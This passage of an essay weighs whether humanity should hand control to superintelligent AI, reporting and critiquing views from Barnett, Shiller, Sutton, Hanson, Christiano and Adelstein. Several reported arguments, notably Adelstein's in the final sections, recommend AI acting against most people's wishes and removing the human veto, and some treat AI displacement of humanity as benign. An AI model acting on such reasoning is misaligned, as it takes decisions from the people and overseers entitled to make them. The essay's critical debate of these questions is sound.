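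Sparrow identified a real loss that comfort does not make up for, but he did not establish how large it is. He called superintelligence "disastrous for humanity", yet allowed that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become its pets. Neither he nor Luck tried to show that the loss is large enough to meet Greaves's test for an existential catastrophe. Most people in history have lived under lords, husbands or kings they could not remove, and it would be strange to conclude that their lives were worth almost nothing.

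### Who would have the right to rule?

A ruler may also lack the right to rule, however well it treats people. This objection came up in a public argument between AI companies in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions who said some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority safely to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view often compare such systems to self-driving cars. They argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, and that it likewise becomes irrational or even unethical to refuse to give AI control once it can prevent disasters better than any person. Anthropic replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had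 often argued for human control, and that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written a few days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said that month that asking people to give up all agency and control in exchange for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch". Altman was predicting what people would accept, and he still needed to argue that they would be right to refuse.

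On 30 November, Altman, his colleague Greg Brockman and OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would answer Sparrow more directly than any promise of good behaviour, because they restrict what the AI can do. They would work only if someone could enforce them on every developer.

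In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece and Rome that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but thought that even if it were true, a society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He said that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

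Amodei grants, for the sake of argument, that the AI would govern better, so this case for keeping people in charge does not depend on people being more competent. The comparison with self-driving cars therefore does not refute it, because a good safety record shows that a machine can drive but does not give it the right to decide where everybody goes.

The case against autocrats applies only partly to AI. People oppose autocrats in part because they are so often cruel or incompetent, and a well-made AI might be neither. But the claim that a people is entitled to make its own decisions, including poor ones, still applies. Independence movements made the same argument to empires that offered them railways and competent courts.

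In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the Bulgarian version of a *New York Times* piece, the columnist Ezra Klein imagines offering Americans a red button that would permanently make China the world's leading power, so far ahead that they could barely follow what was happening at the frontier of science or the economy. In return, they would become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and machines to do their work. Anyone who would refuse to press the button evidently thinks control is worth something apart from comfort. But some of the reluctance probably comes from national rivalry or from doubt that China would keep its side of the bargain, and neither has much bearing on AI.

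If people voted for AI rule, the AI would have a mandate, but only from those who voted, and their grandchildren might be unable to withdraw it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) found it hard to see what role the consent of most of humanity would have, or what democracy could mean afterwards.

Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* turned the argument against Amodei's own company. It objected that a legitimate process would begin by asking whether to build such a technology at all, and that nobody had voted for it. Amodei had told CBS that some combination of democratically elected governments might eventually share in overseeing the technology, but by then companies would have built most of it. The criticism is fair up to a point. Few people think of the steam engine or the internet as illegitimate, though no electorate approved them either. But Amodei expects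 AI to change far more than they did, so he needs public consent more than their inventors did.

### Doing tasks and governing

Amodei also complained that the debate confused two things. One is AI "running the world". The other is AI doing particular jobs from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He called the first a terrible idea. About the second he had mixed views. He expected it to save many lives, but gave four reasons for holding back in places:

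- AI that builds its own successors might improve faster than people can control or adjust to.
- Some uses could destroy jobs too quickly for people to adapt.
- Researchers may not be able to trust an AI's work on making AI safe.
- People would often rather do a thing themselves, even if a machine does it better.

He did not want any single body to settle all such cases. Governments would decide some, companies others, and individual consumers many more. He added that rival executives who talked about human control were selling much the same products as Anthropic.

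The distinction is clear for designing a drug, which isn't governing, and for setting a national budget, which is, but it is less clear in between. Mills recalled that a 2024 essay by Amodei described one possible economy in which AI systems would hand out resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. Deciding who gets what is a large part of politics. In a *New York Times* interview in February 2026, Amodei said that people would want AI to take over where lives and safety were at stake. He has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it was still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover.

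Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could gradually lose the power to govern by delegating one task after another. The size of each task is therefore a poor guide to whether people remain in charge. It is more useful to ask whether they still choose the goal and whether they could take the task back.

Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times. People can still be in control of such work if they decide what to build and understand the result well enough to reject it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, but he did not say where supervision stops being meaningful.

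### Who answers for a decision?

Pope Leo XIV offered a different reason for keeping people in charge, based on responsibility, when he spoke to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. He began by asking what purpose the technology should serve, according to Letters from Leo's *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'* reports that he said AI systems do not feel joy or pain and do not know from within what love, work or responsibility mean. He argued that giving them rights or legal personhood would risk hiding the people responsible for them, and that anyone they harmed would have to confront "a faceless entity". He therefore said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must stay under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". He also wanted people to be able to examine and challenge decisions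 about the development and use of AI, and to obtain a remedy for any harm.

This argument holds even if the AI is rarely wrong. An AI judge that makes fewer mistakes than a human one will still send some innocent people to prison, and somebody owes each of them an explanation and an apology. A system that feels nothing and has nothing at stake may be able to produce the words of an apology, but it is hard to see how it could take responsibility.

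Companies are a partial counterexample. They feel nothing either, but the law treats them as persons, and they can pay for the harm they do. A similar legal status for AI systems might help compensate victims. The Pope worries that it would also protect whoever built or deployed the system, as limited liability often protects shareholders.

A harder problem is that oversight can be a formality. If nobody can follow the AI's reasoning, the official who signs the order takes the blame for a decision that somebody else, or nobody, really made. The Pope's word "informed" rules this out. It implies that people should not delegate decisions about life, freedom and force to systems they can't understand, even if those systems would decide better. It also leaves many cases unsettled, because an AI could run most of an economy without making a decision that clearly belongs on his list.

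### Preferring one's own kind

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, defended human primacy in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He said that most people in the AI industry expect machines to take increasing control of companies and governments. He thought they agreed because they found this outcome inevitable, not because they found it good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He urged his audience to reject it. He argued that humans built civilisation, and that AI systems may join the conversation but it remains a human one. He called this attitude "human chauvinism".

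*Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, published in The Harvard Salient, shared Ball's conclusion but criticized him for having no account of virtue or value to support it. The appeal to history is indeed weak by itself, since a family that founded a company, for example, has no permanent right to run it.

Attachment is a better foundation, because it does not require people to be superior to whatever might replace them. Parents do not love their children for being better than other children, and they would not exchange them for cleverer or happier ones. Someone can care about humanity in a similar way, and want human descendants to inherit the world even if AI minds would make more of it. Philosophers call such a reason agent-relative, meaning that it applies to human beings in particular and an impartial observer need not share it. So even if Greaves is right that replacement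 by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, people could still have good reason to resist it.

The obvious objection is that preferring our own kind is prejudice. Racists have also talked about preferring their own kind, and Luck thought it would be egregiously anthropocentric to wish a wise and benevolent alien civilisation out of existence just because it could interfere with us. Whether the objection is fair depends on what the preference is used to justify. A mother may read to her own children and not to the neighbours', but she may not take the neighbours' food to give to hers. Similarly, people might reasonably choose not to create their own successors, or choose to leave the world to their descendants, without claiming that a digital mind's suffering counts for less. Once such minds exist in large numbers, attachment to our own kind would be a poor reason to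 deny them what they are owed.

The comparison with families has two weaknesses. Family love usually grows out of a shared life, and nobody shares a life with eight billion people. Families can also come to love newcomers, such as adopted children. Moravec thought of robots as humanity's "mind children", and present AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so some people may come to see AI as part of the family.

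Attachment to humanity most clearly supports the view that human beings should continue to exist, and they would if they lost control to AI but stayed comfortable. A parent can be happy to see a child flourish in a country where the child has no vote. To conclude that people should stay in charge, one also has to care about what humanity does and want it to shape its own future.

### What the public wants

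Most Americans appear to want people to stay in charge. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reported that 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 per cent viewed a future run by AI negatively, and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Only 20 per cent welcomed a world without work.

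Teslo may have been too quick to read this as a rejection of AI "gone right". Unlike Sparrow and Luck, people who answer such a question have probably not set aside every doubt about whether the AI would be kind. Their low trust in current systems is likely to affect their answers. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult US citizens how much they trusted AI to "make ethical decisions", 5 per cent answered "a great deal" and 18 per cent "a fair amount", while 36 per cent answered "not at all".

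*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which about eight in ten adults thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. That majority would include people who fear a violent takeover and have no opinion about a gentle one. In an ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll (reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*), 62 per cent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, while only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. But respondents were judging how likely each outcome was, not how bad it would be, and the item about decisions sounds more like personal dependence than loss of self-government.

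Opinion within the field may be quite different. Williams cites one writer, Teslo, who estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, though this figure does not come from a survey.

Polls are most relevant to whether a handover to AI would be legitimate, because a handover that two-thirds of the public opposes would lack consent from the start. Polls cannot settle whether a kind AI would wrong the people it ruled. If the public later came to support a handover, it would matter what had changed people's minds, since by then they might be getting much of their news and advice from the systems that stood to gain power.

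## The case that displacement by AI may be benign

Some writers give equal weight to the welfare of every mind, human or not, so polls would not settle for them whether displacement by AI is bad. They think a future run by AI would be bad only if it contained less of value than a future run by people, and they doubt that it would have to. The philosopher Derek Shiller and the market researcher Dan Faggella hold that the right kind of displacement would be good. The researcher Matthew Barnett thinks that, on one influential moral theory, it could be roughly neutral. The computer scientist Richard Sutton considers it inevitable and encourages people to welcome it. The economist Robin Hanson argues that unfamiliar values will replace present ones with or without AI.

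Some people who think displacement by AI may be benign would accept even human extinction if it came about gently. This is a much stronger position than accepting a loss of control in which people survive and stay comfortable. But anyone they convinced that gentle extinction is acceptable would have little reason to object to the milder outcome.

People who argue about AI risk usually agree that human extinction would be unacceptable. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on a popular podcast had said about AI. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. The optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treated extinction as unacceptable. Shiller does not treat it that way, so better forecasts alone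 would not end the disagreement with him.

### Three moral perspectives

Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, asked how bad it would be if people failed to align AI. He called an AI "unaligned" if it did not share human preferences, even if it was not hostile. He answered separately for each of three moral perspectives.

Total utilitarians want the future to contain as much welfare as possible. Some measure welfare by good experiences and others by satisfied preferences, but neither group minds whose they are. Aligning an AI changes what it wants, but an AI that gets what it wants may add to total welfare whether or not it is aligned. Barnett therefore thought the value of alignment work was very uncertain for a total utilitarian, and plausibly close to zero. He added that human extinction caused by AI differs from extinction caused by an asteroid, because an AI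 civilisation would probably carry on afterwards.

People who care about preserving the human species should reach the opposite conclusion. Hardly anyone wants to die, so AIs that shared human preferences would protect humanity. But Barnett rejected this concern for the species as a prejudice in favour of one species over others. He pointed out that it could justify delaying a cure for ageing by a century, letting billions of people die, to make extinction one percentage point less likely.

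Alignment is also clearly valuable to anyone who cares mainly about people alive now, although Barnett thought such a person should worry about what they would lose by waiting for it.

Comfortable disempowerment does fairly well under all three perspectives. The species survives, people now alive are rich and healthy, and a total utilitarian may see no loss. This is partly because none of the three gives any weight to who makes the decisions. Barnett acknowledged that there are other moral views, and valuing self-government for its own sake is one of them.

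His conclusion for total utilitarians also depends on three premises about the world: AIs have a good chance of being conscious, they pick up something like human ideas of what is valuable, and people would be unlikely to do much better if they stayed in charge. He expected the second to hold because developers train AIs on human writing.

### Whether AIs would feel anything

If only experiences matter, an AI civilisation that felt nothing would be worthless. Barnett thought such a civilisation unlikely. Octopuses and people both seem to be conscious, but their last common ancestor was a simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness has probably evolved more than once. He also noted that most theories explain consciousness by the way a brain processes information, and a computer might process information in the same way. According to global workspace theory, for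 example, a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah disagreed in the discussion under the essay. An animal has to learn with the same brain it thinks with, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to help it learn. AI models learn mostly through gradient descent, a separate training procedure that measures a model's errors and adjusts the numbers inside it. The model never receives the error measurement as an input, so it may have no use for anything like pain. Shah put the chance that something like this was right at roughly 20 per cent, a figure he called "very made-up".

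This objection holds only if developers keep training AI in the same way. Sutton favours systems that learn from their own experience, as AlphaZero mastered Go without studying human games. A system that kept learning from rewards while it worked might resemble an animal more closely, and so be more likely to have feelings. But it would also learn less from human writing, which Barnett relies on to make AI values familiar, so its values might be stranger.

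In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) thinks that joy is probably common among minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, are more pessimistic. Hanson quotes their view that a mechanical mind could feel joy "if we carefully crafted it to have that ability", which assumes that developers can train an AI to be highly capable without making it capable of happiness. Nobody has a test that would show who is right.

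Consciousness could also make an AI-run future worse than an empty one, if the AIs lived in fear. Another commenter on Barnett's essay expected AIs to spend far more time producing things than enjoying them, and suggested that fear and stress might help them work.

### Children, corporations or dogs

People who welcome AI successors often think of them as children. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people can choose to see AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Danaher argued in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that making such beings could make people's lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after those people died.

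Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, replied to this way of thinking in an essay that Barnett quotes. He thought it was just as accurate to compare AI to the corporations people create as to their children. Optimists imagine automated children making strange new art across the galaxy, but Christiano found it equally realistic to imagine an "automated PepsiCo" pursuing some strange equivalent of profit.

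Barnett answered that the automated PepsiCo might still be conscious. He did not think a person's desire for a luxury watch was much worthier than an AI's desire for a paperclip, and he said satisfying either could make somebody happy. He also denied relying on the comparison with children. He was thinking about the AIs developers are likely to build, which would learn from human writing and so would probably want things people could recognise.

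Each comparison assumes something about how AI is trained. Children inherit human feelings and then grow up among people who teach them what matters. Corporations survive by meeting a measurable target, whatever their founders cared about. AI training somewhat resembles both, because developers first train a model to predict human writing and then reward it for doing well on particular tasks. The more those rewards shape the model, the better Christiano's comparison fits. Barnett's answer shows that the success of an AI that resembles a corporation might be worth something to the AI, but not that such an AI would fill the galaxy with good lives.

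One participant in a discussion of Hanson's essay cited a more reassuring comparison by the philosopher Maarten Boudry. Dogs are mostly friendly because breeders have selected against aggression, and developers select friendly AI models in much the same way. But Boudry says an animal is domesticated only as long as people control its reproduction. In the redundancy scenario, AI systems would design their own successors, so by Boudry's standard they would no longer be domesticated.

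### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky has long argued that human values have many parts, and that leaving out even one could ruin the future. An AI that shared every human value except a dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it in every mind, forever. Such a future would have plenty of pleasure but no discovery, friendship or growth.

If Yudkowsky is right, people's comfort would be weak evidence that an AI had good values. An AI that kept people comfortable would probably not be completely indifferent to them. But comfort might be the only human value it had learned.

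The argument assumes that training will leave gaps in what an AI cares about, or at least distort it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly end up wanting something that only resembles helping.

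In the same discussion of Hanson's essay, Falk Lieder argued that the appeal of sucralose was predictable. Animals evolve rough detectors for useful things, and anything new that is similar enough sets them off. Developers could look for such weak points in advance. Erich Grunewald replied that this reasoning would not have let anyone predict poetry, chess or monasteries. He seems right that one can expect values to go wrong without knowing how, which would do little to reassure someone deciding whether to trust an AI with the future.

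Training on human writing makes the most alien outcomes less likely. A model trained on thousands of novels, for example, is unlikely to lack the concept of boredom. But Barnett accepts that an AI could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences, just as a con artist can understand honesty without valuing it. The fragility argument is therefore strongest if training gives AIs knowledge of human values without much concern for them, or if later rewards weaken that concern.

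### Human descendants would change too

Hanson objects that this argument proves too much. If nobody can predict what a mind will want once it leaves the conditions that shaped it, then nobody can predict what future people will want either, and by the same reasoning people should dread their own descendants.

He had already argued that those descendants would be unaligned in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (Hanson, 2023). He began with three assumptions:

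- Culture can change what people value a great deal.
- Over the past 100,000 years, cultures have changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy.
- That pace will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

It follows that people will soon have descendants with very different values, even without AI. Older people who were still alive would have little power against them. Hanson hoped that the younger generations would let them retire on their savings, but did not think this was certain. He concluded that people who fear AI mostly fear change. In an essay for Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributed some of the fear to prejudice against "the very idea of a metal mind".

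Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a debate in which the AI researcher Katja Grace asked Hanson whether human values had really changed that much. Hanson pointed to changes in gender, family, work and religion. Those changes are real, but people have gone on loving their children, enjoying company and disliking pain. An ancient Athenian would be shocked by a modern city but would understand much of what its inhabitants wanted. These constants come partly from having a human body and brain, which an AI would not have.

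Hanson expects AIs to think roughly like people because developers will design them to fit into human social roles. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, thinks this claim needs more argument. The claim is especially doubtful in the redundancy scenario, where AI systems would work mostly with one another and have few human roles left to fill.

A commenter on Hanson's 2025 essay compared changing values to changing the design of an engine. Random changes will almost certainly break the engine, but a good engineer can change a great deal and keep it running. Likewise, people could guide a large change in values and preserve what they care about most. If human culture might otherwise drift as far as Hanson thinks, that is a reason to take more care over human descendants rather than less care over AI.

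### Making way on purpose

Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argued that people should bring about their own extinction once they can create artificial beings with much better lives. He assumed that people could give artificial minds any morally important trait, including consciousness and the capacity for love, and that it would be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, frailty in old age and insatiable desires.

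Shiller's moral premise was that people should greatly improve the lives of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. He started from the less controversial view that it is wrong to wreck the climate for one's own gain, which most people hold even though the choice also affects who is born later. If it is wrong to bring about a worse-off population instead of a better-off one, he saw no good reason to deny that people should bring about a better-off one when this takes little sacrifice. Land, energy and materials are limited, so he thought they should go to the beings who would get the most out of them.

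Harming people is much harder to separate from failing to benefit them when a choice determines who will exist at all. One might reply that a duty not to poison a neighbour's well does not include a duty to dig a second one, but that neighbour already exists and would be made worse off by the poison.

Shiller suggested that each generation could have fewer children than the last, and that the final generation would have artificial companions. He ruled out force and suicide, and he left open whether having fewer children was a duty or just "the good and decent thing" to do. He accepted that people might have a right to choose natural children, and he also suggested keeping a few small human communities for diversity. A small human population that had lost control to AI but lived comfortably would therefore give him nearly everything he wanted.

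He doubted that medicine could improve human beings enough to match beings designed from scratch, because human bodies are hard to repair and take many resources to sustain. He also didn't think that people's imperfections made them irreplaceable. If struggle makes a life better, designers could give artificial beings the right amount of it. They could even give them gambling problems, or neurotic insecurities that usually spoiled their search for love.

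This remark shows how much control Shiller assumes. Developers today train a model and then test it to find out what they have made, rather than choosing its traits from a list. If Yudkowsky and Soares are even partly right about training, Shiller's argument does not apply to AIs made this way. It would apply only to successors that people understood thoroughly, and people would have to stay in control long enough to design them. Shiller acknowledged that readers might take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

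Faggella founded an AI research firm, according to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. He is looking for a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he organised on the subject in New York in September 2025. He told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, like a flame that humanity carries. If AI could carry it further, and experience kinds of bliss that people cannot imagine, he thought people should let it.

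But if consciousness is that rare, people should be very reluctant to let machines that may not be conscious replace them. Faggella cannot use its rarity to show how much is at stake and then assume that AI would be conscious. Barnett can be more relaxed, because he thinks consciousness arises easily. Another guest, a researcher at a major AI company, told Vox's reporter that he did not mind if humans died out, because AIs trained on human writing would preserve the human spirit. A large library would preserve it in much the same sense, but it could not replace its readers.

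The reporter replied that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This is a good answer to anyone who treats people as mere carriers of something more important. But conscious AIs would matter to themselves too, so the reply does not settle who should have the future.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, defended artificial successors for a more modest purpose. They wanted to preserve humanity, and proposed successors as a way to save some of its value if climate change or disease threatened to end it anyway. They thought these successors should be at least sentient or rational. The plan may be sensible if humanity is already facing extinction, but it gives us no reason to step aside otherwise.

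### Whether succession is inevitable

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI through rewards, gave Patel an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation can act for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

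He concluded that AI, or people augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. Patel accepted every step, but the last one is weaker than it looks. The cleverest people seldom run countries, and as Bales's distinction shows, AIs could gain much power to achieve things without taking any from people. The lack of a world government is a serious obstacle to controlling AI, but governments have cooperated without one, for example to protect the ozone layer. The conclusion also covers very different futures, from one shaped by slightly improved humans to one shaped by machines that care about nobody.

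Succession might be terrible even if it is inevitable, so Sutton gave separate reasons to welcome it. He called it a triumph for science's long effort to understand the mind, and one of the great stages in the history of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, while designed minds could understand and improve themselves. He also said that most people have little influence over events now, and that humanity's record isn't very good.

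Patel replied that Russians in the 1900s had good reasons to want change, but should have asked what kind of change before supporting a revolution. He also thought it was not enough to regard AIs as family, because the Nazis were human too. He suggested teaching AIs to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, much as parents give children good values without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on, but he saw merit in teaching general principles.

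He also wanted any change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable. People can volunteer for something only if they could also refuse it, and his first step implies that humanity cannot refuse.

### What a human-run future would be worth

Whether an AI-run future would be worse depends on what a human-run future would be like. Barnett thought that people would spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. Few people are utilitarians, and people who create large numbers of conscious beings usually do it for some other purpose, as farmers do when they raise animals for meat. People might also preserve nature by leaving land and energy unused, even if those resources could support vast numbers of happy digital minds. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, add that if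 people create AIs that deserve moral concern, it will be extremely difficult to keep those AIs safe without mistreating them. A human-run future could therefore contain a great deal of suffering.

A commenter who works on AI safety told Barnett that ordinary spending would hardly affect the value of the future, because someone who sets out to create as many good lives as possible will create far more of them than anyone creates by accident. On this view, the value of a human-run future would depend on its few committed altruists, and the value of an AI-run future would depend on whether AIs had similar aims. Barnett answered that an AI's happiness counts just as much if the AI pursues it selfishly. The commenter agreed in principle, but expected selfish beings to create far fewer new minds.

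Shah tried to show why a utilitarian should still prefer people to an unaligned AI. He imagined a million possible sets of values, of which people hold a thousand, including utilitarianism. If an aligned AI gives each of those thousand an equal share of the future, utilitarianism gets one thousandth. If an unaligned AI instead picks its values at random from the full million, utilitarianism's expected share is only one millionth.

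The result depends on the random choice, which Barnett expects training on human writing to prevent. He also asked why Shah was not equally worried about future people, since utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Perhaps many intelligent beings would think of creating good experiences, as several human civilisations thought of building pyramids. Shah thought that people became utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, and that an AI might not have these feelings.

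### Working out the expected value

An invented example shows how much depends on these disputes. A human-run future would contain 100 units of welfare, while an AI-run future would contain 200 if AIs are conscious and none if they are not. If there is a 50 per cent chance that AIs are conscious, the AI-run future's expected welfare is 0.5 × 200 = 100, the same as the human-run future's. The calculation leaves out people living comfortably on Earth, whose welfare would be a small part of the total.

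| Chance that AIs are conscious | Welfare of the AI-run future if they are | Expected welfare |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 80% | 200 | 160 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | −50 | −25 |

If the chance of consciousness falls to 20 per cent, AIs would need to produce five times as much welfare as people to break even. If they produce twice as much, the expected value is 40. Losing control would then be an existential catastrophe by Greaves's test if the threshold is losing half the future's value, but not if it is losing nine-tenths. If conscious AIs would produce only 10 units because their values are so narrow, the expected value is 5, and losing control would be an existential catastrophe at either threshold. The last row represents AIs that suffer more than they enjoy.

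In a human-run future, people might also fill the galaxy with digital minds, which would be worthless if machines cannot feel. Suppose digital minds account for 90 of the 100 units. The human-run future would then be worth 100 if machines can be conscious and 10 if they cannot, an average of 55. The AI-run future would still average 100, so it would now be well ahead. But people who stayed in charge might find out which machines were conscious before building billions of them, which would narrow the gap.

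Someone who isn't a utilitarian may reject the calculation whatever the numbers are. In the original example, there is an even chance that the whole AI civilisation feels nothing. A utilitarian who cares only about expected welfare would be indifferent between that gamble and a certain 100 units, but a cautious person would not risk the entire future on it. One might also deny any duty to create happy beings, since nobody suffers by never existing. Others might resist because they are attached to their own kind, or because they believe people have a right to govern themselves. A thief who would enjoy some money twice as much as its owner has no claim to it, and AIs would not be entitled to humanity's future just because they could enjoy it more.

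## The case for handing over to the right AI under conditions

Some writers agree with Shiller that AI might run the future better than people would, but expect most AIs to run it badly. They think the danger is handing power to the wrong AI, or handing it over too early. So they have to explain what the right AI would be like and how people could recognise it.

### Which AIs would be good successors?

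In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed a test for whether an unaligned AI would be a good successor. It passes if giving it control of the world is a better choice than taking a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of building an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. This is a demanding standard. If an aligned AI's future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor's future must be worth more than 90. Christiano was thinking mainly about what the AI would do with other stars and galaxies, and much less about people on Earth.

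*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* highlights Christiano's distinction between moral patienthood and moral desirability. A moral patient is a being whose welfare counts. An AI that can suffer is a moral patient, but handing over to it could still be undesirable, because it could do terrible things with a galaxy. Christiano feared that people would confuse the two, especially once companies could design AI to seem sympathetic.

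To show that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, Christiano described a way of building one that he admitted was "completely insane". People would run a computer simulation of Earth, restarting it until evolution produced an intelligent species. When its civilisation was slightly less advanced than ours, they would show it the real world and hand over control. Nobody would have chosen this species' values, so it would count as unaligned. But its history would resemble ours, which Christiano thought made it particularly likely to be a good successor. Its members would also run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than human brains, so they could more easily keep up with any AI they built.

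If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would give up its own world and receive another, and none would have to risk extinction. But a ruthless civilisation would keep its own world and take the other as well. Christiano proposed first testing whether the simulated civilisation would make the same offer to a simulated civilisation of its own. Its members would have to believe their world was real, or they might only pretend to be decent. He added that people can't be sure they aren't inside such a test themselves, which gives even a selfish civilisation a reason to pass.

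One reader replied that predicting how an alien society would behave might be about as hard as aligning an AI. The testers would lack the computing power to fully simulate a civilisation while it ran its own simulations, so they would have to guess its most important decision. Christiano answered that they could rerun the simulation under many conditions and recruit some of the aliens to explain how their society worked. Developers of ordinary AI have a similar problem without that kind of help. They can test what a model does in a laboratory, but they need to know what it would do if it ran the world.

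Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms might recover a quarter of the value that people lost by failing to align it. He thought further work could move this estimate to zero or above 90 per cent. He still wanted people to build an aligned AI if they could, with a good successor as the second-best plan, because an aligned AI would let them keep thinking before they made any irreversible choice.

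### Adelstein's argument

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argued in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that handover should be the goal. The name is a pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, an ethics blogger who wrote the essay while a visiting scholar at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

Adelstein calls an AI "reflective" if it thinks hard about moral arguments and changes its values when the arguments are good enough. People would have to accept more from a reflective AI than from Christiano's first choice, an aligned AI that tries to do what people want, because a reflective AI would sometimes act against most people's wishes after concluding that they were wrong.

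Adelstein gave three reasons to expect such an AI to decide better than people. The first is that it could be more virtuous. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, and their decency is limited, but developers can aim at decency directly. Adelstein thinks current models are already nicer and more reflective than people. He would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, though he does not think Claude is coherent enough for the job. The behavior of current models is weak evidence of how an AI would rule, because a chatbot answering a policy question doesn't have to deal with generals, donors and rivals as a president does.

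His second reason is intelligence. Future decisions may be very hard, such as how to divide resources in space so that rival groups do not waste them all competing. The third is speed, since some threats may require a response faster than any human can think.

An AI adviser could supply much of this intelligence while people kept the final decision. Adelstein expects people to need this arrangement for a time, but thinks it would eventually do worse than a full handover. If the AI is usually right when it disagrees with people, a human veto mostly blocks good decisions, much as an amateur's veto would make Magnus Carlsen play worse chess. People would also ignore the advice that mattered most. They have already made the moral changes they found easy, so the remaining ones will tend to be unwelcome. His example is the suffering of wild animals, which he thinks most people would go on neglecting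 even if a superintelligent AI told them it was very important.

The chess comparison is persuasive because anyone who knows the rules can see that Carlsen has won, but nobody can check a moral decision that way. On Adelstein's account, an AI's most valuable advice would seem wrong to nearly everyone.

### How much a good handover might be worth

Adelstein divides possible futures into three grades:

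- In an optimal world, somebody directs resources according to the right values.
- In a compromise world, somebody directs them according to a bargain among reasonable moral views.
- In an unguided world, nobody directs them by any particular moral view, much as now.

He guesses that a compromise world is worth less than a tenth of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than a tenth of a compromise world. If people keep control, he expects the unguided world. If they hand it over properly, he expects the optimal world if some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them (moral realism), and the compromise world if not.

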